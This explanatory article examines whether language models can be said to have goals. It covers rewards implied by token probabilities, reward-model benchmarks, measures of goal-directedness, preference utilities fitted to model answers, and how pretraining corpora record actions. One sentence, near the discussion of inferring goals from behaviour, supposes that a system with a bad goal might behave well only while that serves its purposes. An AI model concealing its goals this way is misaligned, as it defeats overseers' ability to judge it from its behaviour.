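The ranking depends on the choice of bonus. Rafailov and colleagues mostly work with a version that penalises the agent for departing from a reference model, instead of giving it a bonus for randomness. The return of a response is then $\alpha \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives it. Suppose the reference model writes B 80% of the time and each of the four A texts 5% of the time. Then each A text has a return of 1.10 ($\log 3$), and B has a return of −0.69 ($\log 0.5$). The model's probabilities are the same as before, but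 the A texts now have the higher implied reward. The model's behaviour doesn't determine which reference to use, so somebody has to choose one before saying that the model "prefers" either.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, claim that part of this ambiguity doesn't arise for language models. They accept that in general two rewards can differ by a shaping term and still have the same optimal policy. But a language model's probabilities must add up to 1 at every position, and they argue that this requirement fixes the shaping term and "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity".

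The example above contradicts this. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after we add 5 to every logit, because the softmax divides out any such shift. Rafailov and colleagues treat the shift as a free parameter. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses this "extra degree of freedom" in the softmax to define an energy function, which scores how plausible a text is. That would not be possible if normalisation fixed the shift.

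Chen and colleagues claim more precisely that there is a unique "minimal-norm" reward, the smallest one that fits. Choosing the smallest would pick out a single reward, once somebody had also decided how to measure size across different contexts. But this is a rule for describing a model, and plain next-token training does not enforce it. The penalty that Wulfmeier and colleagues add does push towards smaller rewards, which is a reason to think that the ordinary loss does not select one. The uniqueness claim also holds only under the maximum-entropy assumption that the text came from a soft-optimal source, so it can't be used to show that the source was soft-optimal.

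### The implied reward as a judge of answers

The existence proof is trivial, but it can still lead to a useful tool. Training a separate reward model on human preferences is slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues tested whether the implied reward could replace it. Their version, EndoRM, adds up the implied reward over each of two responses and picks the one with the higher total. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on RM-Bench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. Guessing would score 50.

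| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM (no training) | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork 8B reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Generative Verifier (no training) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

EndoRM's average is 0.1 points above that of the best trained reward model in the comparison, effectively a tie. (The averages are over three difficulty levels. Averaging EndoRM's scores in the four subjects would give 71.45.) EndoRM leads only in chat, and the Skywork model does better in the other three subjects. In mathematics and code, where correct answers are easiest to define, EndoRM is only a little better than guessing.

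The Generative Verifier prompts the same language model with a question about whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the implied reward, where the response is one token long. The same network therefore provides several reward functions of different quality, depending on how someone phrases the question.

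All these training-free methods used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained to follow instructions. Its probabilities therefore reflect what its developers wanted from an assistant as well as what people wrote on the internet. The result is good evidence that a post-trained model's probabilities can help judge answers, but much weaker evidence about what pretraining alone produces.

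In another test, Li and colleagues put different instructions before the prompt. With entertainment instructions, EndoRM picked the right response for 72.1% of the entertainment questions but only 30.4% of the academic ones. With academic instructions, it got 76.9% of the academic questions right and 52.6% of the entertainment ones. They present this as an advantage, since a developer can change the reward without retraining. The implied reward changes with the instructions, as we would expect if the model were predicting what a particular kind of author would write. This makes it look unlike a goal that the model brings to every situation.

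The rewards of individual tokens can be informative too, at least after preference training. Rafailov and colleagues gave their DPO-trained model a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The token rewards, measured relative to the reference model, changed at the two false phrases and hardly changed elsewhere. They checked a few such examples by eye and consider the results promising.

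### Training a model on its own implied reward

Li and colleagues also used the implied reward for reinforcement learning, this time with a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They computed the reward from a fixed copy of the model and trained another copy to maximise it. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gain was largest on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and smallest on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students (19.0 to 20.4).

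This is possible even though the proof shows that the model is already soft-optimal for this reward, because the training has a different objective. In their theorem, the trained model maximises the implied reward with no bonus for randomness, like the policy that always writes B. In the experiment, they kept a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the original model. If $\alpha$ is 1, a penalty that small would still leave A with almost no probability in the five-text example. The training therefore mostly concentrates probability on responses that were already likely.

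Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why this should help. If the expert was soft-optimal, their bound on the trained model's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the response, while their bound for the original model grows with the square of the length, since errors of imitation compound. But some of the gain may come from learning to stop. Every additional uncertain token lowers the total log-probability of a response, so this reward favours short and predictable text. In the example they print, the original model failed to solve the problem, drifted into nonsense and began to output Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. They report no run with a different reward, so the scores alone can't show how much of the gain comes from better mathematics.

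Repeating the process should give no further gain. The trained model is already optimal for the reward, so training it on a reward extracted from itself should not change it. In the five-text example, a model that always writes B has an implied reward of 0 for B and minus infinity for A, so training on that reward would keep it writing B. Li and colleagues argue this from the construction and did not run a second round.

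They also warn that a model with biased or false beliefs could be rewarded for repeating them. Chen and colleagues similarly object that the reward measures how likely a step is rather than whether it is sound. In their experiments on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the plain implied reward raised the success rate on a set of mathematics problems from 46.2% to 53.9%. Their own method reached 65.2%, but it first samples many solutions and discards those that fail a check of the final answer, which adds information about correctness that the model's probabilities lack. Their proof that the filtered reward tracks sound reasoning assumes that only valid reasoning reaches a correct answer, but in one of their own examples two errors cancel out and give the correct answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* instead modifies the reward by adding a term for information gain and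 a weight that controls how much each token counts.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

Developers can build a reward model from a language model in two ways. An explicit reward model adds a small layer that computes a score from the network's hidden state at the end of the response. An implicit reward model scores the response by its log-probability relative to a reference model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same loss and the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

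The implicit models were usually worse than the explicit models at ranking new responses of the kind they had trained on. They also did worse when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into another language. But they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the implicit models' reliance on particular tokens. Training an explicit model on one response also changes the rewards it gives to other responses with similar hidden states, which often means similar content. Training an implicit model raises the probability of the exact words in the response, but may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. "The train leaves at noon" and "Departure is at 12:00" give the same information, but a model can assign them very different probabilities.

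This comparison does not directly test EndoRM, which, unlike these implicit models, has no reference model and is not itself trained on preference pairs. But EndoRM also computes its reward from the probabilities of exact tokens, and there is no obvious reason it would be less sensitive to wording. The finding is also a reason for caution about calling an implied reward a goal, because a person who wants to tell travellers when the train leaves should be roughly indifferent between the two sentences.

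Some researchers had suggested instead that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, a one-billion-parameter implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though it failed to generate any correct routes when tested.

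A model can be soft-optimal for a reward that ranks every correct route above every incorrect one and still almost never produce a correct route, because soft-optimality here includes a penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gave correct routes a total probability of one in a trillion, and training made each of them 20,000 times as likely while leaving incorrect routes about as likely as before. Relative to the reference model, every correct route would then have a much higher reward than any incorrect one, but the trained model would produce a correct route only about once in 50 million attempts.

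## Tests of whether a goal explains what a model does

For every language model, there is some reward that fits its behaviour, so we learn nothing about a model just by finding one. A reward description is informative only if it could have turned out wrong. It should also be simple, hold in new situations, and explain the model's behaviour better than an account that mentions no goal. Researchers have designed several measurements based on these requirements and have applied some of them to post-trained language models.

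### Agents and devices

Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, an observer predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and desires. An observer can take either stance towards anything, so it is useful to ask which one predicts more with less effort.

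*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of several systems. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. This network can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A language model also reacts to the text in front of it, and the AlphaGo example shows that this alone doesn't rule out a goal as a good description.

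Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device hypotheses. In the most general version, a hypothesis gets half as much weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. This deals with Shah's utility function, which gives 1 to whatever the policy does. It takes at least as many bits to write as the policy it copies, so it has no advantage over a device rule.

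The test system moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device rules depend only on the last move and the cell ahead, and there are over 100 trillion possible rules even without randomness. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows how badly each kind of explanation predicted the moves, measured as the negative log of the probability it gave them, in nats.

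| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. An agent is also more likely on the roundabout path, because a device is so unlikely to reach that balloon. The last two rows show the same path, but allowing agents to change goals reverses which explanation is more likely. Each change lowers the probability of the path under the agent explanation, so allowing changes helps that explanation only if they are rare. A language model writing a dialogue between a thief and a detective would change goals at every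 line, which would make it look much less like a single agent.

The result also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. With unlimited computing power, a device rule could contain a planner and a goal, which would add a fixed number of bits to its description. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a version that also penalises hypotheses that take longer to compute.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

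MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random guessing instead of with device rules. For a decision process like text generation, we can write their measure as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \left[\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right].$$

Here $U$ is the proposed utility function, $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $U$, where $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature $\alpha$ from the previous section. As $\beta$ rises from 0 to infinity, $\pi_\beta$ goes from choosing uniformly at random to always choosing the best action. When $\beta$ is negative, $\pi_\beta$ favours worse actions, which is why a mouse that always flees the cheese gets a high score.

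The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility function being tested gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The soft-optimal policy goes to the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$, which is 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2$. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. The score is 0.19, the difference between this and the −0.69 from guessing. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the same utility function, since the cheese is on the left only half the time, but it scores the maximum of 0.69 for one that rewards turning left.

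MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can depend on the policy's own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an average entropy of 3 nats per token. Its implied reward predicts its output perfectly, so the model scores ln 32,000 − 3 ≈ 7.4 nats per token. This score only measures how far the model's text is from random tokens. A useful test needs an outcome that the text brings about, such as winning a chess game.

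MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where the system, which was not a language model, has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made more of the moves random. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the policy was still optimal, but its score for the true reward fell, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies succeed. The score stayed high when they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead. The optimal policy always went to the nearest target square, and a utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

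A high score also doesn't guarantee good predictions in new situations, because the average covers only situations the policy reaches. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early choice that leads them to different parts of the grid.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

If a system fails to reach a goal, it may simply lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its ability a model uses on a task that someone gives it:

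$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

The score measures where the model's average return falls between that of random actions, which scores 0, and that of a system that makes full use of the model's abilities, which scores 1. If random towers of blocks average 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, the score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

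To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In one task, the model has three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues added errors from this test to the true heights, picked the two blocks that looked tallest, and repeated this 10,000 times to find out how tall the model's towers should have been, given how well it estimates heights.

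"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight post-trained models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, and most of the others fell clearly short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the others when they also had to decide which tower to build.

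The models' ranking was similar across four tasks, and also when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell far short of its estimated ability.

These results are evidence that post-trained models don't automatically maximise return on whatever task they get. They come from one simple environment and from models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence about how diligent current models are. Since the prompt supplied the goal, a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the model to keep its outputs short, which would conflict with careful measuring.

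### Utilities fitted to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that the prompt does not supply. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome $x$ a utility with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and fitted these numbers to the answers with the formula

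$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s),$$

where $d$ is the mean utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Unlike the existence proof, this description can fail to fit a model's choices. It uses only 1,000 fitted numbers to describe preferences over 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers checked the fit on comparisons they had held back. Of the 23 models they tested, the larger ones had more coherent preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. A cycle occurs when a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random preferences.

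Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. The models they list are all chat or instruction-tuned, so we can't infer from the trend with size what pretraining alone produces.

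The results are good evidence that large post-trained models answer such questions consistently, but it is much less clear whether the answers come from goals that would guide action. The models never received a kayak, and the painting question also required only a written answer. The fitted utilities also don't predict everything a model says. They imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. They take this mismatch as a sign of hidden values, but it could equally mean that the preferences depend on the format of the question.

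When asked to choose between two outcomes, some models often answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, and others often answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns these answers into an even split, and argue that the models are expressing indifference. The averaging makes the utilities fit better, but an observer in the physical stance could explain the same answers without any preference, using a rule such as "when the options are hard to rank, write A".

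In a side experiment, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One network can therefore produce several sets of utilities, depending on the character in the prompt. The utilities that the researchers attribute to a model may belong to a character too, the assistant that post-training made the default.

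Models' utilities also become more similar as the models get larger, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, though similar post-training could have the same effect. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their method, says the work "fundamentally challenged" the view that model outputs merely reflect biases in training data. But a model's preferences can be coherent and still come from its data. If most writers in a corpus prefer less poverty to a free kayak, a model that predicts them well will have that preference too.

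Fine-tuning can change the preferences quite easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 preference questions to match a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Before this training, the model named its highest-utility option in only 36.6% of the open questions, so the stated preferences of a model of this size weakly predict its other answers.

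### Recovering a known training goal

Researchers can check a method for finding goals by training a model towards a known goal and trying to recover that goal from the model's outputs. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters. They used reinforcement learning to make the models less abusive, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored each trained model's outputs above those of its earlier version.

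Classifying text as toxic or non-toxic with the recovered rewards was 84% accurate for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%). This is slightly better than the classifier that supplied the original reward. In a simpler demonstration with 500 short sentences, the recovered reward ranked the sentences less well. Its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order.

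However, the method relied on knowing the goal. Joselowitz and colleagues compared non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the earlier one, so toxicity was the obvious difference between the two sets. An auditor who did not suspect that the goal concerned toxicity would not know to sort the outputs this way. The recovered reward also describes what post-training changed, much like a reward measured relative to a reference model, and a change in word choice could be enough to produce it. The experiment therefore shows that a known training goal leaves recognisable traces in a post-trained model's outputs, but not that the model pursues that goal.

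### A key with nothing to unlock

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a goal still predicts behaviour when the situation changes. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a maze and moved one square at a time towards a target. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes got larger or more crowded with walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and target, made no statistically significant difference. We would expect this if "reach the target" explains the behaviour and the model has limited ability.

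The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model succeeded in all of these runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, although an agent that cared only about the target would have no reason to favour that route. It reached the target in 71.4% of runs with the key, compared with 75.5% in a matching maze without one.

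The goal "reach the target" predicts most of what the model does, but not its detours towards the key. The model may have learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth collecting, or the instructions may have made the key seem relevant by explaining its symbol. Either way, a habit predicts these moves better than the assigned goal does.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. They found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Some wrong moves may therefore come from errors in the map, in which case they are not evidence that the model lacks the goal.

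### Objections to measuring goals at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score only reflects how well an observer's formal model fits the system. They give the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is then equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a determined search from aimless wandering. If a mouse does run to some cheese, it may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. There are endlessly many versions of a goal, and many of them may fit the behaviour so far. The enlarged target in the grid experiment by MacDermott and colleagues is a real example of this problem.

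Testing for a goal is harder still when there are two mice. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be misleading its rival. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. The same problem would arise with language models that negotiate with people or with other models.

Orseau and colleagues accept that agency is relative to an observer, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals and the alternatives will get the same odds from the same behaviour. They can also move the cheese to test whether the goal is a particular piece or any piece. But they can't find a goal that neither of them has thought to include.

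A more basic limit is that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. A mouse that always runs away from cheese may dislike cheese, or may want it but confuse left with right. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and others that differences between a system's beliefs about the world and the real world limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the system is an optimal maximiser and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for language models. They add that a system with a bad goal might behave well while that served its purposes, which is a reason to examine its internal representations too.

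Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, question whether there is a stable agent that could have the goal. A language model keeps no memory between conversations unless someone puts the earlier text back into the prompt. It can answer the same question differently each time, and small changes in wording can change its answers a lot. If one run produces a cautious negotiator and the next a reckless one, it is hard to say which has the model's goal. Their argument is conceptual, and the measurements above support only part of it. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, rephrased them or put them after long software logs. But replacing Sanders with Trump in the prompt changed Llama's utilities almost completely. So preferences can be stable under irrelevant changes and still depend on which character the model is writing.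 Lack of memory is a weaker objection, since "it wants to win" can predict AlphaGo's moves without its network remembering earlier games.

### What a test on a base model would need

All the measurements of goals above are of post-trained language models, so they are only indirect evidence about next-token prediction. The closest evidence about base models comes from Maar and colleagues, who included some in their study of rhyming. They found that models prepare for a coming rhyme, which is at most a goal within a single couplet.

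Part of the difficulty in testing base models is practical. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A base model would be even more likely to do this, since a transcript contains both sides and the model isn't trained to stop after one of them. Mazeika and colleagues' method would be easier to adapt, because researchers can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from a base model. If pretraining data explains why large models have similar utilities, base models should already show the similarity. But their answers would still describe the speaker implied by the surrounding text.

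A cleaner test uses chess. Suppose we give a base model many positions in which White is to move and has two plausible moves, one better than the other. Half the positions come from records labelled as beginners' games and half from records labelled as grandmasters' games. The model gives the better move a probability of 0.4 in the beginners' games and 0.95 in the grandmasters' games. If the better move improves White's chances of winning by the same amount in every position, the best prediction from the goal "White wins" is a probability of 0.675 throughout, which beats a 50/50 guess by 0.06 nats per move. The hypothesis "play as this kind of player would" beats it by 0.26. If the model instead gave the better move a probability of 0.675 in both kinds of game, both hypotheses would score 0.06, and the goal would be the simpler explanation.

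## What pretraining text records of people's actions

Chess records suit such a test because they contain every move and the result. Most pretraining text contains much less information about what people did. A few developers publish their corpora, so we can estimate how much less.

### What a corpus contains

Developers get most of their pretraining text from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the basic mixture of *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, web pages make up 83.5% of the text, computer code 13.8%, reference material 2.5% and books 0.2%.

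*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3, a successor to the Dolma dataset. The Allen Institute for AI, which releases all its training data, trained the Olmo 3 models on it. The final mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code, 2.6% from mathematical web pages, 0.9% from papers in their original LaTeX, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined.

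Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl web pages into 24 formats. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels then labelled the rest. On pages where the large model was confident, the two agreed 91.8% of the time. Personal blogs made up the largest share of tokens (22.9%), followed by product pages (11.5%), news articles (9.0%) and comment sections (8.3%). Tutorials made up 3.6% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Even after cleaning, 2.2% was spam or advertising.

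The table combines the 24 formats into five groups, which involves some judgement. The last two columns show how the proportions change when developers keep only the pages that a quality filter scores highest. The FineWeb-Edu filter rates educational value, and the DCLM filter rates similarity to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Kind of page (% of tokens) | Cleaned web text | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
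|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and opinions (blogs, news, essays, reviews) | 44 | 39 | 43 |
| Pages that sell, list or identify (products, site listings, data tables, "about" pages, legal notices, spam) | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Explanations and instructions (reference articles, tutorials, papers, manuals, tips) | 15 | 37 | 23 |
| Exchanges (comments, forums, transcripts) | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 2 | 1 | 5 |

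More than a quarter of the cleaned text is of a kind that barely mentions people's actions. The largest group describes what people did, but usually afterwards and in summary.

### Filtering, copies and weights

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English pages. Of the 38.8 billion documents left, two thirds were exact copies of others. Removing these copies, along with near copies and long passages that appeared on many pages, left 9.7 billion documents.

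They then sorted the pages by topic and quality score. To train the quality classifier, they took their examples of good text mainly from conversations with AI assistants and from a forum where people explain things simply. In the example they give, they drop pages in the bottom 40% and include pages in the top 5% seven times.

To set the proportions of topics and sources, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would give the best benchmark scores. This raised code from 1.5% of the available tokens to 6.9% of the final mixture, so a typical piece of code appears about three times. The mixture includes 3.15 billion distinct web documents, a little over 1% of the number they started with.

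### Cutting documents to fit

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), developers usually pretrain with a window of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They commonly join all documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of exactly that length. When a cut falls inside a document, the model trains on the second part without seeing the first.

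Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, give an example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a window of 8. Joining the documents and cutting the result every 8 tokens splits three of them, although only the first is too long to fit in a window. Most documents in the web collection they used have fewer than 2,048 tokens, so most of the cuts are avoidable. Their method groups whole documents to fill each window almost completely, and cuts only those longer than the window.

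In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, avoiding needless cuts to training documents improved reading comprehension by 4.7% in relative terms and the use of information in the prompt by 16.8%. It also made claims unsupported by the prompt up to 58.3% less frequent.

A toy example from the same paper suggests why. The first token of each text is a coin flip, and every later token repeats it with probability 0.9. A model trained on whole texts learns to repeat the first token 90% of the time, and its loss on the second token is 0.33 nats. If every training text is missing its first token, the remaining tokens match each other only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so the model learns to repeat the token it sees with probability 0.82. It still does this when given a whole text, and its loss on the second token rises to 0.35 nats because it relies too little on the first token, which it can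 now see.

Splitting documents matters for records of action because the purpose usually comes at the start and the outcome at the end. If a developer cuts a 40,000-token record of a debugging session into windows of 8,000, only the first of the five pieces contains the problem and only the last shows whether the fix worked. The middle three show commands without the reason for them. A model trained on many such pieces might learn to give too little weight to a stated goal, though Ding and colleagues did not test that.

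Some developers have since changed their methods. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with a window of 262,144 tokens and the packing method from Ding and colleagues. A pilot study for that model found steady gains, especially on long tasks. But according to *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), researchers still understand little about how splitting and packing affect what models can do.

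### Five elements of an action

A complete record of an action includes what the agent observed, its options, its reasoning, the action itself and the outcome. The table scores six kinds of text on these five elements.

| Text | Observed | Options | Reasoning | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam page | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Encyclopedia article on a battle | Partly | No | Partly | In summary | Yes |
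| Forum reply | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Finished program | No | No | Partly | Result only | No |
| Repository's change history | Partly | No | Partly | Saved edits only | Partly |
| Chess game with its result | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

The only action a spam page records is the writing of the page. An encyclopedia article on granite would describe no actions. An article on a battle does describe them, but a historian who knew the result chose which facts to include, and the general had no such selection to work from. A forum reply appears with the question that prompted it, so a reader can see what its author saw. If the reply recommended reinstalling a printer driver, though, the person who asked often never reports whether that worked.

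Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon writing a 40-line function. She tries a library that is too slow, misreads an error message for half an hour, and then finds a similar function in the project and copies part of it. The finished file contains only the 40 lines and perhaps a comment. A repository's change history (the sequence of saved edits, each with a short message) records more, because it shows the code before and after each edit. But *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that it does not show how a developer found the files that needed changing, what she read before editing them, or how test results shaped her later edits. It also leaves unclear whether an edit worked, since an edit that nobody reverses may be correct or may be in a part of the program that nobody uses.

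The chess game comes closest to a complete sequence. The moves determine the position, the rules determine the legal options, and the last line gives the result. Only the player's reasoning and the options they seriously considered are missing entirely. But chess records are a small part of any corpus. Wettig and colleagues' entire structured data category, which includes tables, dictionaries and film databases, makes up 2.1% of tokens.

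A model can sometimes learn things that its training text leaves out. The Othello model that Rofin and colleagues studied tracked the board even though its training text contained only moves, which determine the board exactly. The 40 lines of code, however, don't determine which library the programmer tried and rejected, since many different sequences of work could have produced the same file. A model can learn to guess at a plausible search, but it can't use the file to check whether the guess is right.

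A large share of pretraining text either records no action beyond the writing or presents a finished product without the search that led to it. Much of the text that people consider most valuable presents only the finished product. Academic PDFs and code make up a fifth of the Dolma 3 corpus, and a published proof or experiment normally leaves out the approaches that failed.

### Writing is an action too

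Every human-written text records at least one action, the writing itself. In the terms of the first section, the text gives only some of the states and actions of the writing process, because it doesn't show which sentences the writer deleted or which paragraphs they moved. Writers also often write the summary last, although it comes first on the page. A model that predicts tokens from left to right therefore learns to state conclusions before the work that produced them.

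The larger gap is in the return, because people mostly write to affect readers and the text rarely records whether they succeeded. Product pages make up 11.5% of the tokens in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, and almost none show how many people bought the product. A model could learn from them how sellers write without learning which wording sells. Comment sections, forums and court transcripts record more about outcomes, because an argument may be followed by a reply, a concession or a verdict. But these are a minority of the text, and a single reply is poor evidence of how an article affected its thousands of other readers.

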